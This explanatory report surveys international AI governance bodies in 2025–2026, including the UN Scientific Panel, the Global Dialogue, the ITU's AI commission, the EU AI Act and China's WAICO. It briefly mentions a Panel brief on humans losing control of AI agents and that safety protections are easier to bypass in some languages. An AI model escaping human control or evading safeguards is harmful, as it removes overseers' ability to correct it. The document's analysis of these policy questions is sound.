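UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation covers subjects from data protection to education, and advises governments not to use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour). Governments don't have to follow this advice, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to put each recommendation before their national authorities and report on what they have done about it.

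World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit in New York in September 2024, as part of a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, it was the first agreement among all UN members on digital cooperation and AI governance. However, the General Assembly adopted it as a resolution, so it is not legally binding.

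In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Both ideas came from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a temporary group of expert advisers to the UN Secretary-General. The UN General Assembly (2025) established both bodies on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

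The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and do not represent a government or an employer. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They write one report a year and can also publish shorter briefs on single subjects. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could report that a type of safety test misses dangerous behaviour, but could not recommend that governments require a better one.

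The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who write their own summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate its wording or commit themselves to it. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel deals with military AI.

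The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies began work in January 2025, replacing the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to let Gill's office run the secretariat alone. Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations.

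| Body or text | Who created it | Who takes part | What it produces | Is that binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good summit (2017) | The ITU | Governments, companies, researchers and UN agencies | Talks, workshops and demonstrations | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's member states | Governments | Advice on AI laws and policies | No, though members must report on what they have done |
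| Global Digital Compact (2024) | The General Assembly | Governments | Shared goals and political commitments | No |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (2025) | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's proposal | UN staff | Coordination and support for other bodies | No |
| Scientific Panel (2025) | The General Assembly | 40 experts | A yearly report and shorter briefs | No |
| Global Dialogue (2025) | The General Assembly | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | A co-chairs' summary | No |
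| AI for Good Global Commission (2026) | Apparently the ITU's Secretary-General and the two co-chairs | 44 founding members, 27 of them from business | Calls to action | No |

### What the Scientific Panel did in 2026

The Panel worked quickly. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. On 3 March they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later. Oweke writes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to produce each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts. A seven-year cycle would be too slow for AI, but the AI panel's speed leaves outsiders much less time to find mistakes.

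The main warning in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also identifies a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), highlights some of the more specific findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on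 evidence.

The Panel has since published at least two briefs. On 21 September, it announced the first, on the risk of humans losing control of AI agents, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. A second, on helping countries build the capacity to use AI, appeared by 20 November. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a country can benefit from AI without developing its own frontier models, but access alone is not enough. AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of these, users can bypass the safety protections more easily.

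### What the Global Dialogue did in 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, immediately before the commission's first meeting. The UN says delegations from 163 countries attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also reports more than 1,000 organisations and more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The United States, which rejects the Dialogue according to DENIC, still sent a White House science adviser, who spoke in favour of economic growth and wider use of AI.

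Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This may be because many countries have little access to advanced AI, so their governments worry more about missing its benefits.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views coming together:

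- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build skills as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
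- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These points are broad enough that few governments would object to them. The agreement on human rights also looks weaker in the speeches than in the summary. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's.

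The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* called the Dialogue an important start, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. The open letter to the ITU had praised the Dialogue for including civil society, so critics were comparing the commission with a forum that also has room to improve.

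The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel.

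### What sets the commission apart

Companies take part in all of this work, but they hold most of the seats only on the commission. Oweke counts four Panel members, or 10%, whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. By comparison, about 61% of the commission's members come from business. In the Dialogue, companies can speak and send written submissions, but two diplomats write the summary, and the consultations on common understandings are for governments.

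The Panel's members must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgment, both when they apply and throughout their terms. Neither the commission's *Strategic Overview* nor its "About" page includes such a requirement. It would be useful there too, because the public may not know which companies a president or minister is negotiating with over a new data centre, even though Jassy's role as head of Amazon is well known.

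The Panel is not free of industry influence, however. On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that its funding fit poorly with its warnings about concentrated power, because it comes from three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth. Still, the Panel's members are supposed to set their employers' interests aside, whereas an executive on the commission is there partly because of what the company can offer.

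Tanner and colleagues see the commission as part of a wider trend. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. The commission makes this kind of access permanent, which may benefit its smaller member countries. Togo cannot convene the heads of the leading AI companies as France can, but its minister now sits on a body with several of those companies' senior executives.

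The General Assembly will have an opportunity to change or end the Panel and the Dialogue. But the commission's documents cite no mandate from the Assembly and give no end date or review, so governments have no scheduled occasion to consider whether to keep it.

The ITU also has a part in the other bodies. Guterres noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU reviewed the candidates for the Panel together with UNESCO and Gill's office. The agency also supplies some of the Panel's staff and supports the Dialogue. It knows what the other bodies are planning, so it is well placed to prevent overlap.

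### How will the commission "complement" the others?

As of early December, there was no known direct answer to the open letter's question about how the commission will complement the Panel and the Dialogue.

The nearest thing to a division of responsibilities is the ITU's description of how the July events would follow one another. The Panel would present its findings at the Dialogue, and some of its members would then speak at the AI for Good summit. The summit's policy sessions would build on the Dialogue, and the commission would help to define practical ways forward. The order is sensible, but it is closer to a conference programme and does not settle, for example, whether the commission would use the Panel's evidence or gather its own.

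The commission also had little time to build on the Dialogue in 2026. It met the day after the Dialogue closed and two months before the co-chairs published their summary. It had chosen its focus areas even earlier, before the Panel released its report.

The timing may improve in 2027. The Dialogue is in May, so if the summit is in July again, the commission will have about two months to read the results before it meets. But the Dialogue will be in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology instead of the AI for Good summit. Ministers and executives who attended both in one week in Geneva in 2026 would need to make two trips.

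### The case that the commission duplicates other work

The commission's focus areas closely match the Dialogue's themes. Trust corresponds to safe and trustworthy AI, access to closing divides between countries, and impact to AI's opportunities. The Dialogue's remaining theme, human rights and human oversight, has no focus area of its own on the commission, which therefore gives less prominence than the Dialogue to the subject on which governments disagreed in July.

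The AI commission probably overlaps even more with another ITU body, the Broadband Commission. According to Tanner and colleagues, the AI commission framed its priority at its first meeting as helping people who are still offline, which is already the Broadband Commission's job. The AI commission could add something by focusing on what people need after they get a connection, such as AI that works in their language, but it has not yet defined its role that way.

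Oweke attributes the UN's overlapping bodies to rivalry among its agencies. Several have mandates on AI and digital policy that often clash, and they compete for a shrinking pool of donations. He describes agencies fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own role at another agency's expense. He was writing about the Panel and did not accuse the ITU in particular, but an agency that competes for donors has an obvious reason to want a commission with so many business leaders on it.

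The ITU had also held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU offered the co-chairs' summary of that meeting as a "valuable input" for the Assembly's dialogue. This may well have been partly helpful preparation and partly an attempt to shape a rival forum.

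A more serious worry is that companies could engage in what political scientists call forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the desired answer. A developer at the Global Dialogue is one of more than 1,000 organisations, and has to listen to human rights groups and to governments that want more control over AI. On the commission, it belongs to the majority. An executive who finds the Dialogue unpleasant could send a junior colleague there and still cite the commission as proof that the company works with the UN.

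No published critic seems to have made this charge against the commission outright, and there is little evidence for it so far. Forum shopping is also most valuable when one of the forums can impose rules. Neither the Dialogue nor the commission can make a company do anything, so a company doesn't escape a rule by preferring the commission. For now, it would mainly gain the attention of presidents and ministers. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to forum shop if governments gave the Dialogue the power to negotiate agreements.

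### The case for a division of labour

A more favourable view is that the bodies do different jobs. The Panel assesses the evidence, the Dialogue lets all governments discuss it, and the commission finds people with the money and equipment to act.

UN officials have described the Dialogue in terms compatible with this. Gill calls it a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, and officials said it should complement existing initiatives instead of centralising them. In a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra.

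The design of the two older bodies also leaves a gap. The Panel may not tell governments what to do, and the Dialogue has two days a year for well over a hundred delegations. Neither could easily get a telephone company, a cloud provider and a health ministry to plan a project together. The commission could, and it is best placed to help with access to AI, which governments care about. The legal analysis in EJIL: Talk! concluded that universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the one recurring theme in July that could lead to real commitments.

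The Panel's November brief shows how this might work. The experts found that safety protections are weaker in some languages, and that tests developed with native speakers help a country check how well a system works for its people. Governments at the Dialogue could agree that such tests are a priority. The commission could then ask Google, Microsoft and Anthropic to pay for tests in Hausa and Kinyarwanda and publish the results, while Nigeria and Rwanda supplied the speakers. None of this requires legal power, and each body would do something it can do better than the others.

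But the commission has announced no such project, and it plans to study AI as well as deliver projects. If the ITU's staff write their own studies of AI's effects on work or young people, they will duplicate work that the Assembly gave to the Panel, whose 40 experts have stronger safeguards for their independence. The division of labour would be much more convincing if the commission used the Panel's findings as its evidence and spent its time on projects.

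On balance, the overlap is real but has done little harm so far. The commission has met once and published no studies, so it has had little chance to duplicate anyone's work. The overlap may be a bigger problem for small governments and charities, which have few people who understand AI policy and must decide where to send them.

### Can the UN's AI bodies at least set the agenda?

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), which appeared ten months before the commission, judged that the Panel and the Dialogue would be "mostly powerless" but could set important global agendas. The British think tank saw three main obstacles: too little money, rivalry between the United States and China, and no way to enforce what the bodies agree. It hoped they could still produce new norms, meaning shared expectations about how governments and companies should behave.

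The events of 2026 give this view some support. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the Panel's report had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety and security. That is a real change of agenda, because governments had previously ranked safety and security below capacity-building. Other participants found the July talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

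The commission could help set the agenda, because a company that adopts a norm early makes it easier for others to follow. But it has less authority than the Dialogue to say what the norm should be, because eight national governments chose to join the commission, while every UN member has a right to attend the Dialogue.

In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, warned against two days of scripted national statements. It recommended a multi-year process covering the first two Dialogues, in which governments would deepen their discussions and prepare more structured proposals between meetings. It also suggested producing an "Institutional Coherence Options Paper", which would be a natural place to set out what the commission should do and what it should leave to the Panel.

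The Center on International Cooperation returned to the subject in September with *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In it, Joris de Mooij argued that the Dialogue's results have legitimacy because every country takes part on formally equal terms, but that its main difficulty is getting so many countries to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. He singled out protecting children from AI-related harms as a recurring theme that governments could build on. The commission also plans to study AI's effects on young people, so this subject would be a good test of whether the commission and the Dialogue can work together.

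Governments can formally decide what they want from the UN on AI when they review the Global Digital Compact. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expects the review to take place between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could renew the Panel and the Dialogue, give the UN a larger role or close both bodies down. The commission would continue in any of these cases because it does not depend on the Assembly. To merge it with another body or limit its work, governments would have to raise the matter at the ITU.

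## Does any international body outside the UN make binding rules on AI?

The European Union is the only international body outside the UN with detailed AI rules in force that companies must obey. Its AI Act also covers companies based elsewhere that sell AI in the EU. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, has written a treaty on AI, but too few governments have ratified it for it to take effect. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed a treaty to create an AI organisation for cooperation rather than regulation. The other main bodies publish principles, reports and test results, none of which is binding.

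### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2024, it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), and countries outside Europe can join. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, points out that the convention, unlike earlier AI principles, creates legal duties for states that ratify it.

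Each party to the convention must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights and to stop people from using it to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions. Other articles cover transparency, discrimination, privacy and remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. If a welfare office used AI to assess claims and wrongly refused someone a disability benefit, the government would have to make sure that the person could learn enough about the system to contest the decision and had somewhere to complain. The convention lets each government decide how to meet these obligations.

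Parties have more freedom over private companies. They must address the risks from companies' AI, but can do so either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists three declarations on this choice. Norway and the EU will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures. A party can change its declaration at any time.

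The convention also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI that protects their national security, although they must still respect international human rights law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Developers can spend months testing a powerful model before release, so this exemption could leave an important period of development uncovered.

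Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, which later published the open letter to the ITU, called the duties "overbroad and fraught with caveats" in comments quoted by SecurityWeek. She also questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively. Her criticism seems fair for companies, since two governments could both comply while treating the same chatbot very differently. It is weaker for public authorities, because the convention applies to them in full outside the exempt areas. That coverage matters because a welfare office can do as much harm with AI as a company can.

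Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, governments will mostly check on one another. Each party must have independent oversight at home and, within two years of joining, report to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The conference can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. The European Court of Human Rights cannot enforce the convention, though it can hear a case involving AI under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

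None of these duties applies yet. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It takes effect at least three months after meeting that requirement. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, ratified it in December, it would not take effect until April 2027.

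The convention's signatories include the United States, Canada and Japan, the home countries of all eight AI developers and chipmakers on the AI for Good Global Commission. If all three ratified, the convention would cover these companies. But the United States is unlikely to ratify soon, because it signed in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency and the current administration rejects even the UN's Global Dialogue. China has not signed.

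### How the EU's AI Act reaches companies elsewhere

The EU is unusual among international bodies because its 27 member states have given it the power to pass laws that apply directly to companies. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If Cohere, a Canadian company, sells a model to a bank in Estonia, the Act covers Cohere.

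The Act can cover a company that has no customers in the EU if someone there uses the output of its AI. For example, it could apply to a recruitment firm in India that uses AI to rank applicants for a client whose Madrid office makes the final choice. Without this provision, companies could avoid the Act by running their systems abroad and sending back the results.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers that break these rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

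In July 2025, Meta refused to sign a voluntary code of practice that the EU had prepared to help developers comply with its AI Act. The company lost a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, but it still has to obey the Act, which is binding.

The EU has postponed the law's duties for high-risk AI systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and lifts.

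So the Indian recruitment firm has another year before it must meet the high-risk duties, which include keeping records and arranging human oversight. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake naked images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The Act has limits as a global rule. It exempts military and national security uses, and it protects people outside the EU only if companies choose to apply the same standards elsewhere. A company can also keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with new AI models that could process images. Meta blamed what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. But leaving a market of about 450 million people is expensive, and most large developers have stayed.

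### Principles, codes and joint tests

Four other international efforts have shaped how governments and companies approach AI, and all of them are voluntary.

| Body or process | Who takes part | What it produces | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, including the Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries when the two merged their AI work in July 2024 | AI principles, data and policy advice | Guidance in February 2026 on how companies should manage AI risks |
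| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 countries and the EU, with a larger group of supporting countries | Principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Reports by about 20 organisations on how they apply the code, first published in April 2025 |
| Network of government AI safety and security institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests of AI models and better testing methods | A new name in December 2025 that emphasises measurement and evaluation instead of safety |
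| AI summits | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Declarations by governments and promises by companies | A summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with the next due in Switzerland in 2027 |

The OECD's work is probably the most useful to legislators. Both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system in words close to the OECD's. With a shared definition, companies don't have to work out whether the same product counts as AI in one country but not in another. The OECD's definition became binding only because legislators and treaty negotiators put it into their own texts.

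The Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023 when it chaired the G7, relies on voluntary disclosure. Companies answer the same questions on topics such as testing and security, and the OECD publishes their answers. Customers and journalists can then compare companies, but a company can decline to take part or leave out embarrassing details.

The institutes do more technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests some of the most capable models, and other members of the network include the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Members have run joint exercises to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. The network cannot block a model's release. A member government could use a worrying result to justify a law, but the developer would have no duty to the network.

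The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and focused at first on the risks of the most advanced AI. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to innovation and economic benefits. The 2025 Paris declaration was voluntary, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The New Delhi declaration won much wider support, including from the United States and China, but it was also voluntary.

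### Can China's new organisation bind its members?

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, eight days after the AI for Good Global Commission first met. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the ceremony.

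The agreement creates WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO therefore has a firmer legal basis than the commission. States that ratify the agreement must follow its terms, such as those on membership and voting. But a treaty can create an organisation without giving it power to regulate. The ITU's constitution, for example, does not give the ITU power to regulate AI.

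China has indicated that regulation is not WAICO's purpose. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) describe the organisation as a platform for international exchange and cooperation. They add that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or prevent it from working with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for constraints, but neither the report nor the ministry's statement mentions a rule that members would have to impose on AI developers.

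Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that a Council of member states will make WAICO's decisions, and that members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend.

By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. If all of them ratified, 26 would have to attend a vote, and as few as 18 could approve a decision, or fewer if some abstained. Those 18 could probably settle the organisation's affairs, such as its work programme, against the wishes of the rest. It is less clear whether they could oblige the others to do anything at home. A government that joined because of China's assurances would have good reason to object if they tried.

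For now, WAICO's plans are mostly practical. Sun and Zhou list its priorities as helping developing countries build skills and gain access to AI, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of communications authorities in mostly former Soviet countries, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. In Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

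China had good reasons to prefer this approach. Many developing countries want computing power and training more urgently than new rules, and Chinese companies would benefit if WAICO's members bought their technology. A strict regulator would also have constrained China's own developers.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Africa were also among the first signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July.

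Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that in November China became the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement. The foreign ministry was then still describing WAICO as an organisation in preparation, so many of the signatories may not yet have legal duties to it.

The United States stayed out, and no EU country is among the members named in these sources. India did not join either, unlike Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of large emerging economies. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, warned that India could become isolated as a result. But India still has other ways to influence AI policy, since it hosted the New Delhi summit and belongs to the Global Partnership on AI.

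Countries may soon find it harder to work with both the American and Chinese camps. The US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Georgia would be in a particularly awkward position, since it has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. The two organisations' stated aims do not rule out joining both, since the convention protects people from harmful uses of AI, while WAICO mainly promotes access to it.

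### How many countries are left out?

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report by the UN's temporary advisory body, examined participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, took part in none.

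The count somewhat exaggerated the gap, because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 countries could join. No other country could have joined all seven. The 118 countries that joined none are harder to explain this way, since joining any one initiative would have kept a country out of that group.

No one appears to have repeated the count with the same method, but the number of countries taking part in at least one initiative has clearly grown. Laos and Tajikistan, for example, took part in none of the seven initiatives counted and are now founding members of WAICO. The New Delhi summit also attracted many more governments than the one at Bletchley.

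A signature does not necessarily give a country much influence. A small government may sign a declaration that others wrote, or join an organisation mainly to receive training. The gap in influence between a few powerful countries and everyone else has probably narrowed much less than the gap in participation.

### What does the commission add?

Much of the AI for Good Global Commission's programme repeats work that others have begun. Its focus area on trust covers subjects that the OECD and the G7 have studied for years. On access, it will be one of several bodies offering help to developing countries, and China has at least given a figure for the training it is offering.

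The commission could save time by using this earlier work. For instance, if it wanted a common way to report AI incidents, it could adopt the framework the OECD published in February 2025, which has 29 criteria for describing what happened, who suffered and which system was involved.

In 2025, a network of government institutes published a joint exercise testing AI in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Companies on the commission could use the same methods to test AI in underrepresented languages the institutes have not covered.

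The commission's membership is more distinctive than the topics it covers. Kazakhstan, Namibia and Togo all have ministers on the commission, and all three seem to have been among the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven initiatives in 2024. The summits bring together a similar mix of people, but they also have thousands of other attendees and a new host each time, which makes it harder for a minister to follow up on a request.

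Kazakhstan and Togo also have ties to both China and American companies. They have signed the WAICO agreement and have ministers on a commission whose AI developers are mostly American. If Washington presses countries to choose a side, governments will have fewer places to talk to both. The commission could be one of them, partly because it has no legal power and a government therefore risks little by attending, although Washington could still object to whom that government meets there.

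## What have bodies without legal power achieved?

Bodies without legal power have set shared targets, tracked progress towards them and persuaded companies to publish safety plans. It is much harder to show that they changed what governments and companies did. The Broadband Commission's targets for 2025 had mixed results, and the commission's influence on them is unclear. AI companies have kept some of their voluntary promises, especially those that were easy to keep and to check.

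### How the Broadband Commission works

The Broadband Commission's founders wanted it to expand broadband access and make broadband a higher priority for governments, according to ITU's *Updates on the Activities of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development*. It has more than 40 commissioners and holds two regular meetings a year, while the AI for Good Global Commission holds one. Kagame co-chairs both bodies, which also share members from MTN, Orange and ZTE.

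The ITU's older Broadband Commission has a wider range of members, however. ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband Advocacy Targets* (2025) lists among them professors from Columbia University and Peru's Universidad del Pacífico, as well as Beeban Kidron of the 5Rights Foundation, which signed the open letter about the AI commission.

Temporary working groups do much of the Broadband Commission's detailed work. Under its rules, a commissioner proposes a group and at least four other commissioners must join it. The group normally has six to 12 months to produce a report or another result, which the full commission must endorse. It should include governments, companies, international organisations, and civil society or academics, and it must raise its own money. The commission listed 32 groups between 2011 and 2021, on subjects from financing networks to protecting children online. One, led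 by Novartis and Microsoft, studied AI in health.

The Broadband Commission also sets targets and reports on them each year. It began with four in 2011, added one on gender equality in 2013 and expanded the list to seven in 2018, according to its *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets*. These targets describe what the world should look like by a certain date. Because no government or company promised to deliver a particular share of the result, none breaks a commitment when the world misses a target.

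### Which of the 2025 targets did the world meet?

| Target for 2025 | Latest figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every country has a funded broadband plan, or includes broadband among the services that everyone should be able to get | 167 countries had a plan or similar strategy in 2024, down from 170 in 2022 | Probably missed |
| Entry-level broadband costs less than 2% of average monthly income in low- and middle-income countries | In 2024, mobile broadband met the threshold globally and in every region except Africa, but fixed broadband met it only in Europe | Partly met |
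| 75% of people use the internet worldwide, 65% in low- and middle-income countries and 35% in the least developed countries | 74% worldwide in 2025; 54% and 35% in the two groups of poorer countries in 2024 | Narrowly missed worldwide, probably missed in low- and middle-income countries, met in the least developed countries |
| 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Only 22 to 39 countries have data, depending on the skill | Unknown |
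| 40% of people use digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over made or received digital payments in 2021 | Met |
| Small businesses' connectivity improves by 50% | Most low- and middle-income countries lack the data | Unknown |
| Women and men are equal across all the targets | In 2024, women were 94% as likely as men to use the internet | Missed |

Most of these figures come from a June 2025 report by the ITU and UNESCO, published before the deadline. The worldwide figure for 2025 is a later revision by the ITU (2026), which also estimates that 76% of people are online in 2026. The world therefore reached the main target about a year late.

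The one clear success, the Broadband Commission's target on digital finance, was easy to meet. According to World Bank survey data, about half of the world's adults were already making or receiving digital payments in 2017, the year before the commission adopted the target.

The affordability result looks better worldwide than country by country. Only 65 low- and middle-income countries, about half of those with data, met the 2% threshold for either mobile or fixed broadband in 2024. ITU and UNESCO expected most of the others to miss it.

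Progress toward gender equality in internet use seems to have stopped. The ratio of women's internet use to men's rose from 0.90 in 2019 to 0.94 in 2024. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives ITU figures for 2026 of 79% for men and 74% for women, so the ratio is still about 0.94.

The fall in the number of broadband plans is less worrying than it looks. Some governments let their plans expire because they had adopted wider strategies for digital technology or AI. The target was partly out of date by its deadline, even though broadband changes fairly slowly. A seven-year target for AI would probably go out of date much faster.

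### Does the offline quarter show the limits of voluntary bodies?

When the Broadband Commission began in 2010, only about 30% of people used the internet. Since then, the number of people offline has fallen from roughly 5 billion to 2 billion. Stokel-Walker used the quarter of humanity still offline to illustrate what voluntary initiatives cannot do, but the evidence does not show that the commission is responsible either for the people still offline or for the billions who have come online.

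Internet use rose from about 16% of the world's population in 2005 to about 30% in 2010, or nearly three percentage points a year. It has risen by about three points a year since then, so the Broadband Commission's creation in 2010 made no visible difference to the trend. Growth might have slowed without the commission, but cheaper smartphones and wider mobile coverage are more obvious reasons that growth continued.

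Governments were also interested in broadband before the commission existed. According to ITU and UNESCO, many countries had already included broadband in their plans for recovering from the 2007–08 financial crisis when the two agencies created the commission. A government that expanded its network in 2012 may have been following the commission's advice or carrying out a plan it already had.

The shortfall is just as hard to blame on the commission. Wang reports that 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so most of the 2 billion people offline have coverage they don't use. Many cannot afford a phone. A 2020 survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, cited by ITU and UNESCO, found that nearly 2.5 billion people lived in countries where the cheapest smartphone cost at least a quarter of the average monthly income. Others lack the skills. In China, 49% of people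 offline in 2024 said one reason was that they didn't know how to use computers or networks.

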